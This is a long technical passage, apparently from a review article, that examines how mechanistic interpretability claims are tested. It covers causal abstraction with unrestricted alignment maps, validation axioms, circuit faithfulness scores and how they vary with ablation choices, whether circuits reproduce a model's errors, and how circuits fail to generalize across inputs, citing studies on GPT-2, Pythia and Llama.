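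This explanation gives the right output for every pair of positive inputs. Geiger and colleagues present it as an exact abstraction, but it fails if one intervenes on the new variable. Suppose the inputs are again 3 and 5, and the first two hidden units are replaced with their values on the inputs 6 and 2, which are 4 and 0. The network then outputs half of 4 + 0 + 8, which is 6. In the explanation, the same swap sets the variable to "the first is larger", and the output is 3. The results differ because the hidden units encode the size of the difference between the inputs as well as its direction. The explanation can omit the size in ordinary runs because the inputs determine it, but after a swap the size in the hidden units no longer matches the inputs, which changes the network's output.

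So a simplification built around one output can account for that output on every input and still be wrong about the parts between input and output. A reader can use it to predict the output, but can't rely on it when editing those two units to change the network's behavior.

### A map powerful enough to match anything

In the small equality network, each comparison has its own units, but trained networks are rarely organized this way. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that in a network trained on the equality task, researchers could not find groups of units that matched the explanation's variables. They found a match after rotating a layer's activations, which means describing the same activations in new coordinates that each combine many units. A method called *distributed alignment search* learns the rotation by adjusting it until swaps along the new coordinates change the output as the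 explanation requires.

Most researchers recode activations only with linear functions, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without some such restriction the standard excludes almost nothing. Under their assumptions, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task. The assumptions are fairly mild:

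- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all finite texts can.
- Every layer preserves enough information to distinguish any two inputs.
- From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with at least one spare unit in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

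The proof constructs a recoding for each layer. Since a layer's activations identify the input, the recoding can write the input's number in the list of inputs into every new coordinate. Each variable of the algorithm then gets its own coordinate. If that coordinate contains 17, the variable's correct value can be worked out from input 17. The translation is therefore correct on every ordinary run. Reversing the recoding restores the original activations, so the network's answers don't change.

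Now suppose a researcher takes one coordinate from a run on input 42 and puts it into a run on input 17. The new state has "42" in one coordinate and "17" in the others. No ordinary run produces this combination, so ordinary runs don't determine which activations it should map back to. The mapping in the proof can therefore send it to activations from which the network gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the same swap. There are enough real numbers to do this for every possible swap without using the same activations twice.

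The agreement is perfect, but it comes from the alignment map. The network only has to keep a record of the input and be able to give each answer, and nothing in it has to resemble the algorithm's steps.

### From a proof to trained maps

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find in practice. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained alignment maps of increasing power and measured interchange intervention accuracy on held-out examples.

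They began with a small network that had learned the equality task. With linear maps, they found, as earlier researchers had, that the explanation fitted the early layers well and the third layer much less well, which might be taken as evidence about where the network makes its comparisons. With a non-linear map, the explanation fitted almost perfectly in every layer. The most powerful map scored above 80 percent even on an untrained network with random weights.

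The next experiment used Pythia language models, which had to complete a sentence with the right name. The proposed explanation was an algorithm with one internal variable, which records the order in which the two names appear. Only the two largest models tested, with 160 million and 410 million weights, learned the task. The explanation could nevertheless be matched to models of every size, and the match was perfect for models with random weights. In the 410-million-weight model, an eight-layer non-linear map scored nearly 100 percent throughout training, although the model began to perform the task only around step 3,000.

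The random models don't solve the task, so they don't even meet the theorem's last assumption, and they have no mechanism for the task that the map could have found. With maps this powerful, a perfect score therefore isn't evidence of such a mechanism.

Accuracy was low, however, when Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names. The earlier test used new sentences but repeated the names from training, so a map could do well by memorizing how to handle each name. Accuracy also stayed near 50 percent with every map they tried for one equality-task algorithm, which copies the first input and then computes the answer. They suspect their maps lacked the capacity for it.

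In the 410-million-weight model, the linear map's score rose as the model learned the task, as one would expect of a map that finds something real. This might suggest that researchers should use only linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn that intuition into an argument. Their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so a linear map may also partly learn the task itself.

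A linear map would also miss anything that a network actually stores non-linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that encode a symbol's position by the magnitude of a vector, which linear maps can't separate. They know of no such case for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. If none exist, the restriction to linear maps loses little, but a method that assumes linearity can't determine whether any exist.

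### Implementing an algorithm and explaining a behavior

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep the definition. They place the result in an old philosophical debate. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object runs almost any program. David Chalmers and others answered that the object's parts must also have the right causal relations to one another. The theorem shows that this requirement doesn't rule out the unwanted cases if one can divide the object into parts however one likes.

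In their view, whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which recodings are permitted. If all recodings are permitted, a network implements every algorithm for its task. They accept this consequence because a researcher can use the recoding to control the network. For each change to a variable of the algorithm, there is an operation on the network that has the corresponding effect. But they deny that every true claim that a network implements an algorithm is a good explanation.

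They illustrate the difference with a circuit for the equality task that has two internal parts. One part computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The other checks whether the first pair matches, but nothing uses its result. Recoding these two parts can turn the circuit into the standard algorithm, which checks each pair and then compares the results. But the operations on the circuit are strange. To set "the first pair matches" to false, one has to rewire the part that computes the answer so that it only checks whether the two inputs in the second pair differ. Many people would say that this circuit doesn't really use the algorithm.

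Geiger, Harding and Icard think such intuitions are about prediction. Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of pictures of shapes and faces show the same relation. If the child compares the pictures within each pair and then compares the results, the same skill should work for pairs of arrows, as long as the child can tell up from down. An explanation that depends on an elaborate recoding of the cases already seen gives no reason to expect this. They cite experiments by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a language model would behave on altered versions of a task, such as a price comparison in a different currency.

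They find it hard to see what an explanation of one precisely specified behavior of one system at one time could need beyond an abstraction with some recoding. They add that researchers are almost never interested in something so narrow. Usually researchers have seen only a sample of the behavior, want to know what further training would do, or have only a vague definition of the task.

This reply supports the case for indexing, but it means that a claim based on causal abstraction must also name the class of alignment maps the researcher allowed. If the map can be anything, "valid on these inputs, under these interventions, to within this tolerance" isn't informative. The reply gives less guidance on how to choose the class, and Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right restriction to vary with the kind of system and the task.

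They also stress that Sutter and colleagues found the required maps hard to learn. This was so for the algorithm that stayed near 50 percent, but in most of the other experiments a non-linear map reached a high score. The failure on new names supports their position better, because it shows that testing a map on new kinds of cases can reveal failures that the standard score does not.

### Two inputs that are always equal

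An explanation can also go wrong even when the alignment map is very simple. A forum post, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, describes a model with two inputs, X1 and X2. The model copies X1 to an internal variable X3, which determines the output X5. X2 has no effect on the output. Suppose the only inputs considered are (0,0) and (1,1), so X1 and X2 are always equal.

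The proposed explanation is a chain in which Y1 determines Y2 and Y2 determines Y3. The alignment map correctly matches Y2 with X3 and Y3 with X5, but it wrongly matches Y1 with X2, the input that has no effect.

To test the explanation, we have to say how to carry out each of its interventions on the model. The post uses the natural mapping, in which doing nothing to the explanation means doing nothing to the model, and setting Y2 to a value means setting X3 to that value.

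| Inputs (X1, X2) | Intervention | Explanation (Y1, Y2, Y3) | Model (X2, X3, X5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | none | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (0,0) | set Y2 and X3 to 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| (1,1) | none | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (1,1) | set Y2 and X3 to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1,0) | none | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| (0,1) | none | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |

The explanation passes every test on the permitted inputs, then fails on (1,0) and (0,1).

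This is possible because the list of interventions has an entry for Y2, which the alignment map gets right, but none for Y1. The only way to change Y1 is to supply a different input, which changes X1 and X2 together. If the list instead matched setting Y1 to 1 with setting X2 alone to 1, the explanation would fail, because starting from (0,0), the model's output would stay at 0 while the explanation's output would become 1.

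But that test would put the model in the state (0,1), which is outside the input domain. Within the domain, "the value of X1" and "the value of X2" are the same function of the input, so no test there can distinguish them. Choosing between them requires either interventions that make X1 and X2 differ or an examination of how the model's components are connected.

In the comments on the post, a reader replies that some explanations should be allowed to hold only on a narrow set of inputs, since networks do learn mechanisms that work only in typical cases. Such an explanation should state its condition, which here is that the two inputs are equal. The author agrees that stating the condition would make the predictions correct, but denies that it would make the explanation a good account of the mechanism, even on those inputs. On this view, researchers look inside a model to learn how it works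 and use that to predict what it will do on untried inputs.

Another reader points out that for any explanation valid on a finite set of inputs, one can construct a second model that behaves identically on that set but differently on one further input. The author finds this unsurprising and says the main objection is that the explanation attributes the original model's behavior to the wrong input.

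Both sides have a point, because they are judging different claims. "When the inputs are equal, the output equals X2" is true, and the reader's condition is enough to establish it. "X2 causes the output" is a claim about what would happen if X2 changed and X1 didn't, and it is false. Indexing the explanation to equal inputs preserves the first claim but leaves the second untested. People may still read the second claim into a diagram with an arrow from X2 to the output. To prevent this, the list of allowed interventions has to include an explicit note that nobody changed X2 by itself.

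### Checking every step as well as the output

Interchange intervention accuracy compares only final outputs. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) objects that this doesn't directly check whether the explanation's intermediate steps correspond to the model's, and proposes four axioms that compare the steps too.

The axioms apply to a network together with a *decomposition*, a list of components that run one after another, such as its layers. The explanation must have one step for each component. For each step, an abstraction function translates the network's activations into the explanation's terms, and a concretization function translates back. In the small equality network, abstraction turns the first two units into "match" or "no match". Both (1,0) and (0,1) mean "no match", so concretization must map "no match" to one of them. Either works because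 this network only uses the sum of the two units.

| Axiom | What the researcher runs | What must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prefix equivalence | the explanation from the input up to a given step | the intermediate result with the network's translated activations |
| 2. Component equivalence | one step of the explanation, starting from the network's translated activations | the result of that step with the network's translated activations |
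| 3. Prefix replaceability | the explanation up to a given step, then the rest of the network | the final output with the network's usual output |
| 4. Component replaceability | the network with a single component replaced by the explanation's step | the final output with the network's usual output |

Each axiom must hold for every step with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs drawn from a stated distribution. Palumbo and colleagues estimate ε by counting failures on a sample, and calculate a confidence interval for it. If 1,000 random inputs produce no failures, the usual 95 percent interval still includes error rates up to about 0.37 percent.

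They tried the axioms on a small transformer trained on a logic problem called 2-SAT. Each input is a formula such as "(A or B) and (B or not C)", and the model has to decide whether some assignment of true and false makes the whole formula true. They generated a million formulas that could be satisfied and a million that couldn't, each with ten clauses and at most five variables, and used 60 percent of them for training.

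To explain the first of the model's two blocks, they studied which parts of the formula its attention heads draw on. They concluded that this block turns the formula into a list of clauses. That method wasn't enough for the second block, so they had a program learn decision trees, which are sequences of simple tests, to reproduce what the block does. On their account, the second block checks the formula against different assignments. Five variables have only 32 possible assignments, so even a small model has the capacity to do this.

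Their other test case was a well-known explanation, by Nanda and colleagues (2023), of a small transformer that does modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a third). The original evidence examined components one at a time, so it resembled the second and fourth axioms but included nothing like the first and third, in which errors can build up from step to step. Palumbo and colleagues applied all four axioms and report that the explanations of both models satisfy them.

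The cumulative axioms matter because small errors can add up. Under the first axiom, each step works from the output of the explanation's previous steps, while under the second, each step starts from the network's own activations. Suppose an explanation has 50 steps, and each is wrong on 2 percent of inputs. If the errors all fall on the same inputs, the whole explanation could be right 98 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, all 50 steps are right on only about 36 percent of inputs. If each step fails on a different 2 percent, every input has a step that is wrong. All three outcomes are compatible with a 2 percent error rate per step, so only a test of the whole sequence can tell them apart.

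The axioms don't solve the two earlier problems. In the equal-inputs puzzle, the wrong explanation satisfies all four axioms with no error as long as the distribution contains only (0,0) and (1,1), because X2 always has the value that X1 should have supplied.

Unrestricted translation functions are a problem for these axioms too. If a layer's activations identify the input, an abstraction function can recover that input and compute the intermediate result specified by the explanation. This satisfies the first two axioms for any algorithm with the right number of steps. For the other two, the concretization function can return the activations from any input that gives the algorithm the same intermediate result. The final output will be correct if the algorithm and the network give the same answers on every input. Palumbo and colleagues describe the axioms as necessary but perhaps not always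 sufficient, and in this case they aren't sufficient.

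## What does a circuit's faithfulness score measure?

A circuit's faithfulness score measures how much of a model's performance on a task remains when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. The usual score compares averages over a dataset, so a circuit can get a perfect score and still give different answers from the model on individual inputs. Matching averages is a much easier test than the step-by-step agreement that Palumbo and colleagues require.

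### How researchers calculate the score

A language model computes a number called a *logit* for every word that could come next, and words with higher logits are more probable. For the sentence about Anna and Tom, researchers usually subtract the logit of the wrong name, "Tom", from that of the right name, "Anna". This *logit difference* is positive when the model gives the right name a higher probability. A difference of 2 means the right name is about seven times as probable as the wrong one.

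To score a circuit, researchers compute the average logit difference three times: for the full model, m(M), for the circuit with everything else ablated, m(C), and for the model with everything ablated, m(∅). Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, use the formula

share recovered = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

A circuit scores 1, or 100 percent, if it matches the model's average, and 0 if it does no better than an empty circuit. Some researchers assume a baseline of zero and divide m(C) by m(M).

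Another method compares the probabilities of all possible next words. If the model gives word w the probability p(w) and the circuit gives it q(w), the *KL divergence* between them is

D = Σ p(w) · ln(p(w) / q(w)),

where the sum runs over all words. The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise, so an error in one direction can't cancel an error in the other. *MechRL* (2026) rescales it so that a perfect match scores 1 and the empty circuit scores 0. The measure has a practical drawback, which *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports for one small model: rounding turned some tiny probabilities into exact zeros, and the divergence became infinite.

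### Two inputs on which the measures disagree

Suppose a dataset has only two sentences. The model's logit difference is +4 on the first and −2 on the second, so the model gets the second wrong. A circuit has a logit difference of +1 on both. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the two names are the only possible next words.

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's logit difference | +4 | −2 | +1 |
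| Circuit's logit difference | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Model's probability for the right name | 98% | 12% | 55% |
| Circuit's probability for the right name | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| KL divergence | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.53 |

With a baseline of zero, the circuit recovers 100 percent of the task score. But it is much less confident than the model on the first sentence, and it gives the right name on the second, where the model gives the wrong one.

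The mismatch shows up in the average divergence, where this circuit does worse than an empty circuit that gives each name a 50 percent chance (0.53 versus 0.47). On a scale where the empty circuit scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1, this circuit scores about −0.15.

The score also depends on whether researchers average before or after computing the percentage. If they compute the percentage for each sentence first, they get 25 percent and −50 percent, which average to −12.5 percent.

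### The circuit for choosing a name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found the circuit for this task in the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 144 attention heads. They call the task *indirect object identification*. The model gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3 percent of their sentences, and the average logit difference is 3.56.

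The circuit Wang and colleagues describe has 26 heads. Some detect which name appears twice. Others steer a third group, the "name movers", away from that name, and the name movers then copy the remaining name to the output. To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations outside it with averages from sentences of the same form that mention three different people. The circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's, or 87 percent of it.

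"Interpretability in the Wild" also showed that faithfulness alone wasn't enough. Ablating all the name movers in the full model reduced its logit difference by only 5 percent, because other heads took over. The paper therefore proposed two more criteria.

*Completeness* requires the circuit and the model to remain similar when researchers remove the same parts from both. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough for the task. A proposed circuit that includes only one of them is perfectly faithful. But if researchers remove that one from both the proposed circuit and the model, nothing remains of the proposed circuit, while the model still does the task. For the GPT-2 circuit, removing random sets of heads or whole groups of heads revealed only small differences. But a search for the sets whose removal caused the largest differences found some of up to 3.09,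 or 87 percent of the model's original logit difference.

*Minimality* requires every part of the circuit to affect the score, at least when some other parts are removed. All the heads passed, although some changed the score by only about 1 percent.

Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit that leaves out the backup heads and the "negative" heads, which push against the right name. Its average was 0.1 away from the model's, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, even though the simpler circuit contains less of what the model uses.

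Many researchers now use an easier completeness test, in which they ablate the circuit itself and check whether the behavior disappears. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applies this test to 16 circuits of 20 neurons each, with one circuit per prompt. Fourteen of these circuits reached a faithfulness of at least 0.95. Ablating the circuit reduced the predicted word's probability to a fifth or less in only 11 cases, which suggests that other parts of the network also supported some of the models' predictions.

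### How the test changes the score

The 87 percent figure depends on how Wang and colleagues did the ablation. In 2024, Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with several reasonable variations.

A circuit's faithfulness score depends partly on whether researchers ablate nodes or edges. Ablating nodes leaves all the connections between the remaining heads intact, while ablating edges also cuts any connection that the circuit doesn't list. Miller and colleagues got much higher scores when they ablated edges. Their scores were lower when they took the replacement activations from individual sentences instead of averages, and when they ablated every word position instead of only the relevant ones. Ablating edges at the relevant positions best represents the original hypothesis, but its median score was well over 100 percent. Some other combinations gave scores below zero.

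The score rose steadily as Miller and colleagues used more sentences to compute the averages. It also varied greatly from sentence to sentence, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Such extremes can occur when the model's own logit difference is close to zero, since the formula then divides by a tiny number. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, marks a score as invalid when its denominator is too small, and reports results for several kinds of ablation.

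No simple correction would make the different tests comparable. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined circuits for copying sequences in five Pythia language models. Measured accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept every outgoing connection of the circuit's components than when they kept only the selected connections. The stricter edge test therefore lowered the result in their experiments, but it raised the result for the GPT-2 circuit.

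A score above 100 percent usually means that the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. If the components inside a circuit add 5 to the logit difference and the rest subtract 1.5, the model's total is 3.5 and the circuit recovers about 143 percent of it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that leaving out harmful components can also cancel the effect of leaving out helpful ones. A circuit with only half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones might appear to recover the model's performance exactly.

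This becomes a bigger problem when a program searches for circuits with high scores. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) describe ACDC in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The program tests a model's connections one at a time and removes those with little effect. When they had an early version maximize the logit difference on the name task, it went through circuits with values from 1.5 to 5.0 in a single run, although the model's value was about 3.55. They came to prefer KL divergence, which penalizes a circuit for doing the task either better or worse than the model.

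### Circuits that don't make the model's mistakes

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (September 2026), Zhang, Geng and colleagues tested whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes. They split each dataset into inputs the model gets right and inputs it gets wrong, then measured how often the circuit gives the same answer as the model in each group, which for a mistake means the same wrong answer.

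For the name task, they generated 100,000 sentences, of which GPT-2 got 884 wrong. They scored circuits on all 884 errors and on 10,000 of the sentences it got right. The table shows the results, using average activations as replacements, for the circuit by Wang and colleagues and for circuits from three automated methods.

| Circuit | Share of logit difference recovered | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
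|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 26 heads | 96% | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 117% | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 99% | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | 149% | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Tossing a coin to choose between the two names would reproduce about half of the model's errors. All four circuits reproduce fewer than that because they often still rank the correct name higher when the model doesn't.

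An overall agreement rate would barely reflect this. The model is wrong on fewer than 1 percent of the sentences, so a circuit that always gave the right name would agree with it more than 99 percent of the time without reproducing any of its errors.

Switching to KL divergence doesn't solve the problem either. All three automated methods selected connections to match the model's output probabilities, including on its errors, but errors are so rare that they contribute little to the average. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the weight in an experiment with ACDC, agreement on errors rose from 9.3 to 37.0 percent, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7 to 91.0 percent.

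The gap also appeared on harder tasks, so rarity doesn't fully explain it. Gemma-2, a model with 2 billion weights, gave wrong answers to 38 percent of the science questions used to find its circuit. A circuit with 1 percent of the model's connections matched the model's answer on 80.3 percent of the questions the model got right and 54.4 percent of those it got wrong.

Some of this gap may arise because a slight disturbance can change a model's choice when it only barely prefers its wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers chosen by equally narrow margins. Several of the gaps on science questions became much smaller, and for one Llama circuit the gap reversed. On the name task, the gap remained for every circuit they tested.

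Not every circuit had trouble reproducing errors. A small four-layer model was wrong about a third of the time when predicting the next argument name in a program's documentation. One EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4 percent of the model's errors and 65.6 percent of its correct answers. Reporting only the gap between these two rates would be misleading, because it can also shrink when a circuit gets worse. For the hand-built circuit on this task, changing the ablation reduced the gap from 41.3 to 8.2 percentage points, mainly because agreement on correct answers fell from 77.1 to 47.2 percent.

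Zhang and colleagues then searched for further heads, each at a particular position in the sentence, that would restore the errors when added to the name circuit's original 26. On 26,000 new sentences, adding 63 of these raised agreement on errors from 14.2 to 75.1 percent and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 points. Random additions of the same kind raised agreement on errors to at most 41.3 percent. Biasing the circuit toward the wrong name, by enough to lose as many correct answers, raised it to 20.4 percent.

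Many of the 137 errors that the added heads restored depended on the object that one person gives the other. In one test, Zhang and colleagues kept the sentence unchanged but replaced what the added heads read from the object's position with what they would read from the word "snack". The circuit then went back to the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. The object should be irrelevant to who receives it, but it affects how strongly the model avoids the repeated name, and the original explanation omits this effect.

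### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

Researchers also use faithfulness scores to choose between circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether the score identifies the better of two circuits of equal size. It used four tasks with published circuits: choosing a name, completing a year so that it is later than another, predicting an argument name and forming an acronym. It also used ten artificial tasks from a benchmark in which the models' mechanisms are known.

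For each task, they calculated KL divergence on 100 prompts and treated a lower divergence as a higher faithfulness score. They then ran the circuits on 100 new prompts, replacing activations outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, and measured how often each circuit gave the model's answer. For the year task, they accepted any year that was late enough. They counted a pair of circuits as misranked if the one with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts.

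They first made alternative circuits by swapping parts of a published circuit for other parts of the model, so no search method influenced the result. When they used activations from other prompts as replacements, the score misranked 4.4 to 7.8 percent of pairs of circuits, depending on the task. Using zeros instead was often much worse, and on the year task it raised the rate from 4.4 to 53.4 percent. In those misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher score did 25.5 percentage points worse on average.

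Geng and colleagues then compared circuits from four automated methods. On the four language tasks, again using replacements from other prompts, the score misranked 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs. Scores based on logit or probability differences had similar error rates.

Most of these mistakes were small. The average loss from choosing the wrong circuit was between 0.9 and 2 percentage points for the four methods. Each circuit was tested on 100 prompts with three sets of replacement activations, so on tasks with one answer per prompt, one percentage point is three answers out of 300. KL divergence and answer agreement also measure different things, and a tiny change in probability can reverse a close decision, so some disagreement between them is inevitable. It doesn't always show that the circuit with the better score has the wrong mechanism. The large losses with zeros are stronger evidence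 that the test itself can be misleading.

To find out why, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs that the score had misranked on both sets of prompts, each with a loss of at least half a percentage point. They suspected that the ablation was giving the remaining components unfamiliar inputs, so they restored some of the model's original signals outside the circuits. They tried up to 50 combinations of restored signals for each pair, and for 96 pairs they found one that reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5 percent of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

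This supports their explanation, although a restored signal may also supply information that the circuit couldn't compute by itself. There are so many combinations to try that a similar search might also reverse some correct rankings. The experiment therefore shows that the ranking depends heavily on the surrounding signals, but it doesn't provide a better way to score circuits.

### What a circuit is supposed to leave out

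There is a good argument for using task scores despite these problems. A circuit is supposed to isolate one computation, not everything that affects the output. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the logit difference because a component that raises the logits of "Anna" and "Tom" equally doesn't change it. The score is therefore unaffected by components that make names in general more likely to come next. Under KL divergence, a circuit would score worse for leaving those components out, even if the researcher only wants to know how the model chooses between the two names.

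Mueller and colleagues also think researchers may reasonably want different things from a circuit. Some want the components that help a model do a task, while others want every component with a strong effect, including those that hurt performance. For the first aim, the paper's benchmark averages the share recovered over circuits of many sizes, and higher is better. For the second, it averages the distance between that share and 1, and lower is better.

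The two aims can lead to very different circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one version of EAP-IG scored 3.20 on the first measure and 0.04 on the second, for the same model and name task. A set of circuits that recovers 320 percent on average must have an average distance from 100 percent of at least 220 points, or 2.20, so the two scores must come from different circuits.

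So a circuit can explain how a model gets an answer right without explaining its mistakes, just as an account of long multiplication needn't explain every slip a student makes. But this defense doesn't cover the object's influence, which the name circuit omits. The object can change the model's choice between the same two names, and the logit difference is meant to isolate that choice. The average barely reflects this influence because the object changes the answer in so few sentences.

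A faithfulness score is already tied to a behavior, but often to a narrower one than the accompanying text suggests. The original result for the name circuit is that 26 heads recover 87 percent of GPT-2's average logit difference on 15 sentence templates when the other heads' outputs are replaced with their averages over three-name sentences. The claim that this circuit explains how GPT-2 chooses the name is much broader. To support it, a researcher would at least have to show that the circuit usually gives the same name as the model, including when the model is wrong.

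## Does a circuit found on one set of inputs explain the model on others?

A circuit found on one set of inputs often doesn't explain the model on others, even when a person would call the task the same. But a search can also return different circuits for different inputs when the model works the same way on all of them, so a change in the circuit doesn't by itself show a change in the mechanism.

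### Simplified models that match only on familiar inputs

An early test of this kind used simplified attention heads rather than circuits. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, such as "([])", with 20 kinds of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The models had to close each bracket with the right kind. They did so every time on patterns of opening and closing seen in training, almost every time on new patterns, and about 75 percent of the time on strings with deeper nesting.

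An attention head selects which positions to read from by comparing a list of numbers from the current position, the query, with a list from each earlier position, the key. Friedman and colleagues used a sample of 1,000 training strings to simplify the second layer's queries and keys in two ways. The first method kept only the few directions along which they vary most. The second sorted them into clusters and replaced each query or key with the center of its cluster.

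With just four directions, the simplified model made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost perfect. Anyone who had studied only the simplified model would have underestimated the original. Friedman and colleagues think the simplified model kept coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and lost finer detail that the original needs for unfamiliar strings.

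A third simplification erred in the other direction, doing slightly better than the original on deeper nesting. The head usually gives almost all its attention to one bracket, so the researchers made it give all its attention to the highest-scoring one. This version matched the original on both familiar and new patterns. It did better on deeper nesting because the original sometimes picked out the right bracket but also gave some attention to others. A simplification can therefore match the original on one kind of new input but not on another.

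The researchers also trained larger models to predict the next character in Java programs, then simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but deeper nesting within Java made no clear difference. One head was important for repeating a word from earlier in the program. Simplifying it reduced agreement with the original model on such words to 75 percent in Java and to as little as 61 percent in the other languages.

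Building the simplification from more varied inputs might narrow these gaps. But a feature can be important for new inputs and still account for little of the variation among queries and keys, and a method that keeps only the largest variation would drop it.

### The worst cases within one dataset

A circuit can also fail on inputs from the task it is supposed to explain. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the worst cases of three published circuits, which choose a name, complete a year and predict an argument name. For each task, it ran the circuit 1,000 times on each of 1,000 prompts, with replacement activations from a different prompt each time, and measured the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's.

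| Circuit | Average divergence | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a name | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Predicting an argument name | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Completing a year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

These divergences are large. If the model gave one next word a probability of 100 percent, a divergence of 5.15 would mean that the circuit gave that word about 0.6 percent, and a divergence of 14.64 would mean about one in two million. However, the test was harsher than usual because uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso let a prompt and its replacement differ in the place and the object as well as the names. In the original dataset for the name task, only the names differed.

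Many of the worst cases for the name circuit involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. The dataset has only eight objects, so the circuit might do even worse on others. For the argument-name circuit, seven of the ten worst cases took their replacement activations from the same prompt, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit then tended to predict "file", although the prompt being tested didn't contain it. A claim about a circuit's input domain should therefore also cover the prompts that supply the replacement activations.

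The year circuit held up much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer was the same as the model's.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that a circuit faithful on a distribution of prompts is also faithful on any subset of them, within the same tolerance. This is true if the tolerance applies to each prompt, but not if it applies to the average. Suppose a circuit's average divergence is 0.1 and romantic objects appear in 1 percent of the prompts. The average divergence on those prompts could then be as high as 10.

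Random testing can put an upper bound on how common such failures are. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,282 independent samples are enough to find, with 95 percent confidence, a level that the divergence exceeds in at most 5 percent of cases. Finding a level that it exceeds in at most 0.1 percent of cases, with 99.9 percent confidence, takes 31,236 samples. Random sampling cannot bound the divergence in the very worst case, however many samples are used.

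### One circuit for two tasks

A dataset may also contain prompts that the model handles in different ways. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed two tasks to test what a circuit search does with such a dataset. One was addition, such as "10 + 50 =". The other was *entity binding*, in which the model is told, for example, that the medicine is in box D and the rose is in box C, and must then say what box D contains.

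They used the automated method EAP-IG on a Llama model with 8 billion weights and kept the 5 percent of connections with the highest scores. The table gives the share of the model's logit difference that each circuit recovered.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 92% | −17% |
| Entity binding only | 12% | 60% |
| Half of each | 92% | 70% |

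The addition and entity-binding circuits were nearly useless on each other's prompts, but the circuit found on the mixture did well on both. Of its connections, 28 percent appeared in both single-task circuits, 15 percent only in the addition circuit, 55 percent only in the entity-binding circuit and 2 percent in neither. It looks like two circuits joined together, but its scores don't show this.

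The result doesn't hold for every mixture and method. With EAP, a cruder method, the circuit found on the same mixture scored 71 percent on addition but only 8 percent on entity binding. Rai and colleagues conclude only that a search can merge two mechanisms without any sign in the score.

### Variants of a single task

The same thing could happen without anyone mixing tasks on purpose. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, each differing in difficulty, wording or subject matter. In the name task, for instance, they added a third person, used the passive voice or replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others.

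They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit scored lower than the new variant's own circuit by more than chance would explain. To estimate the effect of chance, they repeatedly drew random samples from each variant's 200 test prompts and measured how much the same circuit's score varied. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
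|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a name | 3 | 14 | 4 |
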